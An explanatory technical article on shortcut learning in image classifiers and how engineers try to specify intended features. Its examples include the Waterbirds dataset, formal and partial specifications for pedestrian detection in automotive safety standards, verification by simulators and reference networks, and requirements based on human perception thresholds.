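# How to specify which features a vision model should use when its learned shortcuts are unknown

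## What it means to tell a vision model which features to use

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which combine an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers run photographs that people have labelled through the network and adjust the weights a little at a time to move the outputs closer to the labels, so nobody writes the rule for recognising a bird by hand. They then test the network on labelled photographs kept out of training, which usually come from the same source.

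A feature is any property of an image that a model can compute and use in its decision, whether or not people can name it. The curve of a beak is a feature, and so is the average blueness of the lower half of the picture. The intended feature is the property that the people who set the task want the model to base its decision on. A proxy feature, also called a shortcut or a spurious feature, correlates with the label in the training photographs but is not the intended feature. For example, people mostly photograph ducks on water, so water is a proxy for "duck".

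A label gives the correct answer for an image without identifying the features a model should use to reach it. The label "waterbird" on a photo of a duck on a lake is equally consistent with classifying the photo by the bill, the feet or the lake. Telling a model which of these to use requires a specification, which is a statement, separate from the labelled examples, of what the model must do or what it must base its decision on. It might be a written definition, or a rule that the answer must stay the same when the background changes. The rule is only a partial specification, because every correct bird classifier must obey it but it does not determine whether a given bird is a waterbird.

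### The Waterbirds photographs

A standard test bed for this problem is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They designed it so that both the intended feature and the proxy would be known in advance. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, were labeled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The rarest combination, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

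For testing, the researchers put each kind of bird on both backgrounds equally often. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, with the average weighted to match the training mix. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of class and proxy feature where it did worst, was 60.0%, while guessing would give 50%. Worst-group accuracy is measured because the average can hide such failures. Waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training images, so a model could mislabel all of them and its weighted average would barely change.

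Sagawa and colleagues then gave the training procedure information that the labels lack by tagging every training image with its background as well as its class. They trained the network to reduce the error of whichever of the four class-and-background groups had the highest error. This method, combined with a strong penalty on large weights to keep the network from memorising the training set, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty. The tags work as a specification because they identify the proxy, but they need not identify it exactly. On a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and sex as the proxy, the researchers replaced the tag for sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant tags. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct tag and 37.8% for ordinary training.

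Even in a dataset this artificial, the intended feature came from a human decision that could be wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats a finding by Asgari and colleagues that three of the species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds. Correcting such an error takes an ornithologist, because training on the faulty labels would not reveal it.

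The tagging method also depends on the 5% of images in which bird and background disagree. Under perfect confounding, the proxy feature and the intended feature always agree in the training data, so there are no such images to give weight to. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, all on matching backgrounds. Ordinary training on it gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

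### A worked example

We can show how this happens with two numbers per image. Let s be the evidence from the bird itself, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let b be the signal from the background, and suppose that b = 2s in every training image, so the background always matches the bird and its signal is twice as strong. The model computes the score w_s × s + w_b × b and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. It is trained to give a score of +1 on waterbirds and −1 on landbirds.

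Substituting b = 2s turns the score into (w_s + 2w_b)s. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy w_s + 2w_b = 1, and each fits every training image without error. Their scores differ only when someone reverses the background, so that b = −2s.

| Rule | w_s | w_b | Sum of squared weights | Score in training | Score with background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 1 | 0 | 1 | s | s |
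| Break-even | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | s | 0 |
| Smallest weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | s | −0.6s |
| Background only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | s | −s |

Ordinary training produces the weights in the third row. Engineers typically use gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If both weights start at zero, w_b moves twice as far as w_s at every step, because the background number is always twice the bird number. The weights keep that ratio until they fit the data, at w_s = 0.2 and w_b = 0.4. Of all the pairs that fit the data, this one has the smallest sum of squares. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same fact about gradient descent from zero in its analysis of a simple network. For a waterbird over land, the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model answers "landbird".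 It is wrong on every image with a reversed background, although it made no errors in training and received the correct bird evidence every time.

The strength of the background signal determines whether the model classifies reversed images correctly. If b were 0.5s instead of 2s and the labels stayed the same, the same procedure would end at w_s = 0.8 and w_b = 0.4. The score on reversed images would then be +0.6s, which is right every time.

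A single counterexample would repair this toy model. One waterbird over land adds the condition w_s − 2w_b = 1, and the only pair that meets both conditions is w_s = 1, w_b = 0. A counterexample is less effective with real images, because they contain many other numbers that a model can use to memorise exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear model with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. Another was a proxy, ten times as large, that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data where the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test cases where the proxy agreed with the label and on about 30% of the rest.

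The model had used the noise inputs to fit the hundred or so exceptions in its training data. That took smaller weights than using the reliable input would have, and Puli and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the exceptions are few enough and the proxy and the number of noise inputs are large enough. Their remedy is a training objective that pushes the margin, the label multiplied by the score, towards the same value on every example. In their linear problem, with fewer inputs than examples, only the reliable input can produce equal margins. The remedy doesn't help under perfect confounding, because every pair of weights that fits the bird example, including the pair that uses only the background, gives a margin of exactly 1 on every training image.

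### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may use different features. The problem is different when a proxy carries extra information. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a medical judgement, perhaps one that drew on facts absent from the photograph, so the most accurate model for those photographs would have to use it. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so a model that ignored the background would lose no accuracy, but the training data don't single out that model.

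To find out how much room this leaves, the same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease diverged similarly on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training set.

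So a good test score does not show that a model is the one somebody wanted, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for required behaviour directly. They borrow the word "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, which a test on specially designed inputs can refute. For Waterbirds, the contract is that the model's answer must not change when the background is swapped. This is easy to write because someone already knows that the background is the proxy.

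### Which of two equally good features a network uses

Random seeds account for only part of the variation, and some features have a systematic advantage. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and made two of these properties predict the label perfectly. They trained a network on these images, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its activations to see which properties the classifier could recover. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly recoverable and shape much less so, in some layers less than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more recoverable, although other researchers report that ImageNet models rely on texture. The ranking matched how recoverable each property was from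 the untrained network.

An experiment of this kind measures what a network represents, meaning the information its activations contain. Reliance is the degree to which the output changes when the feature changes, and a model can represent a feature without relying on it. In the worked example, a model with w_b = 0 still receives the background number, but that number doesn't affect the score. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that screens job applications: it may represent an applicant's gender, as long as changing the gender would not change the score. In a specification, "do not use the background" is therefore a weaker requirement than "contain no trace of the background", and a training penalty on reliance targets only the weaker one.

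Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, directly measured how much a model relies on each feature. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, the intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. They varied the proxy feature's predictivity and made it more available by scaling it up. After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including those where the features indicated different classes, and checked which feature its answers followed. They then subtracted the statistically best classifier's reliance on the proxy from the network's, since some use of a correlated proxy can be justified.

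When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With enough scaling, they did so even when it was less predictive, for instance when the proxy was 64 times larger and had a predictivity of 85%, against 90% for the other feature. Adding layers made the bias worse. The researchers also derived a formula for a two-layer network with a standard nonlinearity. Under several approximations, they found that the network always favors the more available of two equally predictive features.

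The data explain why linear models showed little bias in these experiments, unlike in the bird example. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that sometimes conflict, so one linear rule fits best, and scaling up an input only shrinks its weight. In the bird example, the two numbers never conflict, so several rules fit equally well and the size of the inputs determines which one the model learns.

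In images, availability seems to depend a good deal on area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tended to rely on whichever shape covered more pixels. On Waterbirds, they found that networks were more sensitive to the background than its predictive value could justify. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. The factor of 2 in the worked example crudely represents effects like these.

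A perfect proxy can therefore be harmless if it is hard enough to learn. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two small pictures into one image. The lower half was the intended feature, and the upper half was a proxy that agreed with it in every training image. They estimated difficulty by how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles. With coats and dresses below and aeroplanes and cars above, the proxy was the harder of the two, and a ResNet-18 still classified 99% of images correctly with the top half blanked out. When they replaced the aeroplanes and cars with handwritten zeros and ones, which are easier than clothes, accuracy on the lower half alone fell to 51%. In another pairing, a white patch above handwritten digits, accuracy averaged 69% with a spread of 20 points over four runs, so difficulty does not always predict the outcome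 closely.

These results help predict what a network will learn, but they don't determine which features it should use. Murali and colleagues decided that the lower picture was the intended one. If they had made the task telling aeroplanes from cars, the network that did so well on clothes would count as relying on a proxy, even though the images, labels and weights would all be the same.

### What people may not know

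In Waterbirds, the researchers know both the shortcut and the intended feature because they made the pictures. Elsewhere, people may not know which proxy the model has learned, may not know what the intended feature is, or may recognise the intended feature without being able to state it. Each of these gaps can occur without the others. Almost anyone can tell a duck from a sparrow without knowing which details of a lake a network has picked up. A hospital may discover that its skin classifier uses ink marks, and rule them out, without having a written description of what a malignant lesion looks like. People who recognise a pedestrian at a glance may fail to write a definition that covers a child on a scooter or a worker half inside a van.

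Much of the work on shortcuts addresses only the first of these gaps, by finding the proxy and removing it. In the worked example, suppose the images also contain a third signal that nobody has noticed, a camera tint with the value t = 3s. An engineer finds the background proxy and forces w_b to zero. The remaining condition is w_s + 3w_t = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are w_s = 0.1 and w_t = 0.3. When the tint is reversed, the score is −0.8s, so the repaired model is wrong on every such image, and by a wider margin than before. Banning one named proxy only partly specifies which features to use, and training then relies on whichever remaining feature is most available. The instruction "use s" would have ruled out both the background and the unnoticed tint, but someone has to define s in a form that a training procedure or a test can apply.

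Newer systems still have this difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on questions that people find easy, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Researchers have tried to supply the missing statement in quite different ways. The ten cases below are ordered roughly from those where people can provide most of the specification to those where they can provide least.

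## Pedestrians: trying to write the definition down

Engineers who build safety-critical software normally write down what a program must do and then check the program against that document. For cars, the main standard is ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. Engineers who follow it must be able to trace each software component to a written safety requirement, and each requirement to a hazard, such as following another vehicle too closely. Pedestrian recognition is hard to specify this way because nobody has a complete written description of what a pedestrian looks like.

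Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed every requirement in the software part of the standard for use with machine learning. To estimate the effect of a missing specification, they counted how many of the recommended checking methods would still work, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (which examine the design and code) and about half of the testing methods no longer work, even if engineers can interpret the model. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, as is usual with neural networks, 97% of the testing methods still work but only 26% of the verification methods do.

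The labelled training photographs cannot replace the missing document. They are a finite and possibly unrepresentative sample, while a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within ten metres" covers an unlimited number of scenes. Fitting the photographs is also not an independent check on the network, because training adjusted the network until it fit them.

### What engineers can write down

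Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, and a separate one for the dataset. They define a partial specification as a constraint in a formal language that every input-output pair must satisfy. Let F be a classifier that takes an image I and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it contains a pedestrian. A complete specification allows exactly one answer for each legal image, while a partial one allows at least one for each and both for some. Three kinds of constraint are relevant here.

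| Constraint | Formula | Pedestrian example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition C | If I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes | Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing | A person in a wheelchair, with one arm, or with the head hidden |
| Necessary condition C | If F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C | Less than eight feet tall | Every other object under eight feet |
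| Invariance under a change g | F(g(I)) = F(I) for every I | Shifting the scene one pixel to the right, or adding snow | Which answer is correct |

Together, the first two conditions settle the easy cases. They classify a standing figure with all its limbs as a pedestrian and rule out a ten-foot lamp post. They leave both a wheelchair user and a dustbin undecided, so a classifier could answer "yes" to every undecided case, or "no" to every one, and still satisfy the specification. Salay and Czarnecki suggest having an ordinary program apply the written conditions first and pass the undecided images to a trained network.

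Even the easy cases have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki say their two conditions hold only "with high likelihood". A performer on stilts may be more than eight feet tall, and a mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding a contextual constraint that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, but this doesn't rule out a mannequin on the pavement outside.

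Invariance is easy to specify because it only compares two outputs of the same classifier, so engineers don't have to describe the pedestrian. But it is a weak requirement, because a classifier that outputs "yes" for every image satisfies every invariance. For a program that draws a box around the pedestrian, engineers need equivariance, a more general property written F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), which requires the box to move when the scene moves.

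The shift rule is also too strong if engineers apply it literally. If a one-pixel shift can never change the answer, neither can a thousand-pixel shift, so the classifier would have to answer "yes" even after the pedestrian has left the picture. Engineers must therefore restrict the rule to images in which the pedestrian stays in view, which requires knowing where the pedestrian is. Snow raises the same problem, because enough of it hides anybody. One way to set the limit is to measure how much snow people can see through and require the model to recognize pedestrians through the same amount.

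### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also wrote their sufficient condition in first-order logic. In simplified form, an image satisfies it if it contains parts l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

Leg(l) and Leg(l′) and Arm(a) and Arm(a′) and Torso(t) and Head(h),

where the legs are distinct, the arms are distinct and the parts are connected. The formula is precise, but a computer can't evaluate it on a photograph, which is a grid of brightness values. It would first need a test for whether some group of pixels is a leg. A trouser leg, a prosthesis and a leg seen from above have no more obvious a common definition than pedestrians do. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem: the formula defines one concept that nobody can fully specify in terms of four others. The height condition has the same defect, although it looks like a simple measurement. To convert pixels into feet,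 a program must already have found the outline of the object and estimated its distance.

As a remedy, Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that a program can fit to the pixels. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, an older detection method that represents an object as parts that can shift relative to one another. Although developers still train it partly on examples, Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because a person can inspect the figure and understand what it covers. But labelled photographs again determine what counts as a leg, and training can pick up proxies for legs just as it can for pedestrians.

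### Checking the reasons for an answer

Two of their proposed requirements concern features directly. Developers must show that all features the model uses are causally related to its output, and analyse test results to confirm why each test passed or failed. Their example of an unacceptable feature is an image's average pixel value, because bright photographs might happen to contain more pedestrians in some dataset even though brightness doesn't make anything a pedestrian. They suggest finding such features with LIME, a program that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and then having an expert judge whether the parts that contributed most were relevant.

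Taken literally, the causal requirement excludes nothing, because any feature a model relies on has a causal effect on its output. To exclude average brightness, the requirement has to mean that the feature bears on whether a pedestrian is really there. LIME doesn't measure that, so the expert has to judge it. Someone who doesn't know the intended feature therefore can't meet either requirement.

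That knowledge doesn't have to be written down, however. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification. If an explanation shows that the network responded to a zebra crossing and ignored the person on it, the reviewer can reject the result. Approving all the features a model uses is much harder. The reviewer would need a complete list of them in terms a person can judge. A heat map over someone's legs doesn't show whether the network used their shape or the texture of denim.

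Reviewers may also disagree about what the task is. Salay and Czarnecki list "within X meters of the road" as a possible constraint on pedestrians. An engineer who wants the model to recognise people anywhere would call closeness to the road a proxy, while one who thinks "pedestrian" means a person in traffic might call it part of the definition.

### Filling gaps in the photographs

Even a partial list of what pedestrians can be like may help developers choose training images. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, built such a list automatically. WordNet, a dictionary database, was too narrow because it defines a pedestrian as a person who travels by foot, which excludes wheelchair users. They instead collected words that appear near "pedestrian" in Google's digitised books and kept those with related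 meanings. They also ran two programs on 52,010 photographs from five datasets, one to detect objects and one to name the relationships between them.

The result is a semantic network, a set of simple statements such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair", "pedestrian does jaywalking" and "pedestrian riding horse". Some are wrong, including "pedestrian has-a motorist", because the program chose the verb from the noun's part of speech. Barzamini and colleagues then looked for statements that had no matching image in CityPersons, a dataset of street photographs, and added 2,797 matching images from the other datasets.

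They measured the effect with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the pedestrians, draws accurate boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms. Adding the selected images raised the score of a detector called Darknet-53 from 0.15 to 0.27 on images held out from training. Adding the same number of random images raised it to 0.25, so most of the improvement came from having more varied photographs of any kind. The paper's text puts the gain from random images at about one point out of 100, but its charts show ten. The test also favoured the selected images, since 395 of its 841 photographs came from the same search for missing concepts.

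The semantic network specifies what the dataset should contain and leaves the choice of features to training. Adding photographs of wheelchair users helps by making it harder for the vision model to rely on a walking posture, but the model could start to rely on the wheels. The list also contains "pedestrian walking on sidewalk", and more such photographs would strengthen a proxy. The grounding problem also remains, because a trained detector decides which photographs contain a wheelchair.

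### Letting a simulator define the pedestrian

In a driving simulator, a program draws each pedestrian from a list of settings, so the correct answer is available without anyone having to find it in the pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to state a requirement for the perception system as a whole. Let s be a full list of settings, including the number and positions of pedestrians, the weather and the road. The simulator g turns s into an image g(s), and the perception network p must recover the settings from the image:

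p(g(s)) = s for every possible s.

Since exact recovery is unrealistic, the paper also gives a version that tolerates a small error, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. Developers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as decoration. The aim is to prove the statement for every scene the simulator could draw, using a logic solver, which is a program that either finds a case violating a formula or shows that none exists.

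Their worked example is far simpler than a street. A script places white one-pixel obstacles on a small black square, and a network must output "change direction" whenever at least one obstacle lies in the bottom half. Even a square nine pixels wide allows 2^81 images, about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to test one by one. The researchers state in the abstract that they proved the network correct on this problem, but in the body of the paper they defer the results to a later version. They had not yet built a way to translate a realistic simulator into logic, which the method would need for real streets.

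A simulator can rule out some proxies. If it has separate settings for the pedestrian and the pavement, and the proof covers all their combinations, the proof will fail for a network that infers pedestrians from pavement. In terms of the bird example, the simulator breaks the link b = 2s by generating every pairing. But it cannot rule out a proxy that its own drawing routine always adds. If the routine gives every simulated person the same unnaturally sharp outline, a network can satisfy the equation by detecting sharp outlines and then miss real people. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore require the images to be realistic and to cover diverse situations, but judging whether a drawn pedestrian is realistic enough takes the same knowledge of pedestrians that engineers could not write down.

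### Specifying the vehicle's behaviour

Engineers may not need to specify the perception component. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue that engineers should specify the behaviour of the entire system. For instance, they could require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, without referring to pedestrians or pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki similarly ask developers to consider whether they need machine learning at all. Engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using radar and laser sensors, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. But detecting obstacles isn't enough when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it then has to identify which is the person. It also isn't enough if the car should allow for a pedestrian moving less predictably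 than a rolling bin.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned the whole-system approach into a software toolkit. A user states a rule for the vehicle in a logic that can express timing, and the program searches simulated scenes for a violation. In one experiment, a broken-down car and some traffic cones blocked the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the vehicle was supposed to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the vehicle's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed.

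The search exposed the failure without anyone having to suspect that the network depended on colour contrast. But someone had to include the car's colour among the things to vary, and a search over positions alone could have missed the failure. The rule also doesn't restrict which features a network uses. If two networks use different features and neither causes a violation in the simulated scenes, both pass, even if one of them would fail on a real road. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need some specification to test the perception component itself. They suggest inferring an approximate one from observed behaviour and other material, which again raises the question of whether the examples reveal the intended feature.

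### Using another network as the definition

If people cannot write the definition of an object in logic, a second network can take its place in the formula. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network f that steers a car and a separate network g that only detects stop signs. The requirement is then

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate, for every image x.

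A solver can check this because both networks are arithmetic. Xie and colleagues tested small classifiers for handwritten digits and German traffic signs against a simpler rule of the same form: if g recognises a particular class, f must name that class. For the digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For the signs, whose images they had shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the rule for every network. They think the low resolution explains why the rule held.

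The value of such a proof depends on g. A network g that never answered "yes" would satisfy the rule with any f. When the solver finds a disagreement, a person still has to decide which network is wrong. A mistake that both networks share is worse, because the solver can't detect it. Two networks trained on the same confounded bird photographs might both rely on water, and the solver could then prove that they agree. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on a different dataset, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies might supply reference networks. A different dataset helps only if it lacks the same proxy, and ducks are usually on water in other datasets too.

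Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, put words back into the specification and let a network interpret them. They used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space. Captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a concept direction for "metallic", and an image contains more of the concept the more closely it points that way. This lets a developer write rules such as

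if the classifier predicts "truck", then wheels > ears,

meaning that wheels must be more strongly present than ears. To apply the rules to an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18, the researchers fitted a linear map from its internal activations to CLIP's. This partly answers the grounding problem, since "wheel" now has a meaning that a computer can evaluate. CLIP's training data supplies that meaning, including any proxies for wheels that the data contains.

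The rules came from human annotations of a ten-class image collection. A concept counted as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of that class's training images. Each rule required one relevant concept to outrank one irrelevant concept. Trucks had six relevant and twelve irrelevant concepts, which gave 72 rules, and the ten classes together had 522. A frequency threshold cannot separate intended features from proxies. "Text" counted as relevant to trucks because most of the photographed trucks had lettering, even though a truck doesn't need lettering. Mangal and colleagues say they would expect experts to provide the rules in practice.

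On test photographs of trucks and cars, most of the rules held most of the time, except those involving text on trucks. This shows only what the classifier represents, and its "truck" answer could still depend on the lettering. A proof over a wide range of internal activations would be better evidence, because if the answer didn't depend on wheels, the solver could probably break the rule by lowering "wheels" and raising "ears" without changing the answer. When the researchers attempted such proofs, the rules held only in small regions. For trucks and cars, each region where every rule held contained only one valid point. The researchers attribute many of the violations to noise, because the regions also included activations that no real photograph would produce.

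A developer can also build named concepts into the classifier, as in concept bottleneck models, but someone must still choose the concepts.

### Current practice and ISO/PAS 8800

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest that few begin with a definition. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 practitioners from five companies. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and personal contacts, so the group may not represent the industry elsewhere.

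The practitioners had difficulty specifying requirements in advance. They relied instead on descriptions of the system's operating conditions, such as road types and weather, and on scenarios within those conditions. One said a team starts with a rough set of requirements and finds out through road testing "exactly how we want to behave". Seventeen of the 19 discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. A company can state that a car should collide with an object no more than once in a billion hours, but it is hard to work out from this what a perception network must achieve or how precisely people must label its training images.

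Some of them described defining pedestrians as a data problem. One asked how to tell whether a dataset covers enough variety of children, and whether to measure this by the child's size in the image or by the surrounding conditions. Others worried about the labels, because annotators may mark people less accurately on rainy nights, and they disagree about which lane a vehicle is in while the camera car is changing lanes. In such cases the annotators are in effect writing part of the specification before anyone has agreed on what it should say.

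The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a document on AI in road vehicles. (ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", before a full standard is ready.) The document builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise someone. Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, set requirements for the datasets and check the data against them, and monitor the system after release. They must also assemble an assurance argument, a documented case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not define a pedestrian, so each developer still has to decide what the network should recognise and what evidence would show that it does.

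## Human performance as the requirement: what people still recognise, the model must recognise

People who cannot define a pedestrian can still say whether a photograph shows one, and researchers can measure how much blur or frost makes them get it wrong. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes using such measurements as a specification. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's. The measurements set how much blur or frost the model must tolerate, which a requirement for invariance alone does not specify.

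The requirement has three parts: a formally defined change to the image, a range of strengths, and a statement of which outputs must stay the same and which must move with the image. One test added random noise to a street photograph. A formula based on human vision predicted that people would not notice noise with a variance of up to 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mislabelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. Both differences violate the requirement, although the second corrected a mistake.

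That test used the formula in place of human participants. Two years later, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) reported experiments with about 2,000 people and extended the idea to changes that people can see but cope with.

### Measuring what people tolerate

The researchers started with 50 image changes from two public software collections. They kept those that matched a hazard in *CV-HAZOP*, a checklist of situations that can make computer vision fail, such as a badly focused camera. That left 45, of which 31 could vary continuously in strength. They then took one change per checklist entry to get the final eight, which include blur and frost but not fog.

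Software settings are a poor measure of strength, because the same setting affects different images differently. Brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car, while brightening a pale one can hide it. The researchers therefore defined the visual change Δv between an original image x and an altered image x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

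Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. A Δv of 1 means that none does.

Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, five people judged each of 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs and five judged each original, which gave 80,000 answers in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers grouped the answers by visual change and looked for the level at which people's performance dropped significantly. This gave one threshold for accuracy, t_c, and another for agreement with the answers on the originals, t_p. They repeated the experiment with four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide.

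| Change | t_c, ImageNet | t_p, ImageNet | t_c, CIFAR-10 | t_p, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
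| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

The thresholds apply only to the task and the kind of image that produced them. For JPEG compression, both thresholds are 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Within ImageNet they seem stable, since random subsets containing 60% of the images gave statistically indistinguishable curves. They also depend on the size of the experiment, because with more answers the test would detect smaller drops and the thresholds would be lower. The contrast thresholds on ImageNet look odd because answers start to change long before accuracy falls, but this can happen if new mistakes and new corrections cancel out.

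### Checking a model

The thresholds give two requirements for a model f. Let A(0) be its accuracy on the original images and A(t_c) its accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c. Correctness-preservation requires

A(t_c) ≥ A(0).

Let S(t_p) be the share of images on which f gives the same answer before and after a change with Δv ≤ t_p, and let S(ε) be the same share for the very smallest changes. Prediction-preservation requires

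S(t_p) ≥ S(ε).

The second requirement compares the model only with itself, so engineers can check it on photographs that nobody has labelled.

Hu and colleagues work through the check for a ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, where t_c is 0.91. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within that limit. The model was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions, a drop of 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To be 95% confident that accuracy had not fallen, they added 1.645 standard deviations to the drop and required a total of zero or less:

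0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

The total is above zero, so the model fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

None of the 13 models tested satisfied the requirements at this confidence level. Yet the same models recognised cars with 95.5% to 99.7% accuracy on the standard robustness benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which apply each change at five preset strengths.

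The count of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human range ends only where there is evidence that accuracy dropped, whereas a model passes only if there is evidence that its accuracy did not drop. A model whose accuracy truly stayed the same would pass only about one time in twenty. In the ResNet-50 example, sampling error is so large that accuracy on noisy images would have to exceed accuracy on the originals by 0.0100. That would require an accuracy of 100.5%, so even a perfect score would fail.

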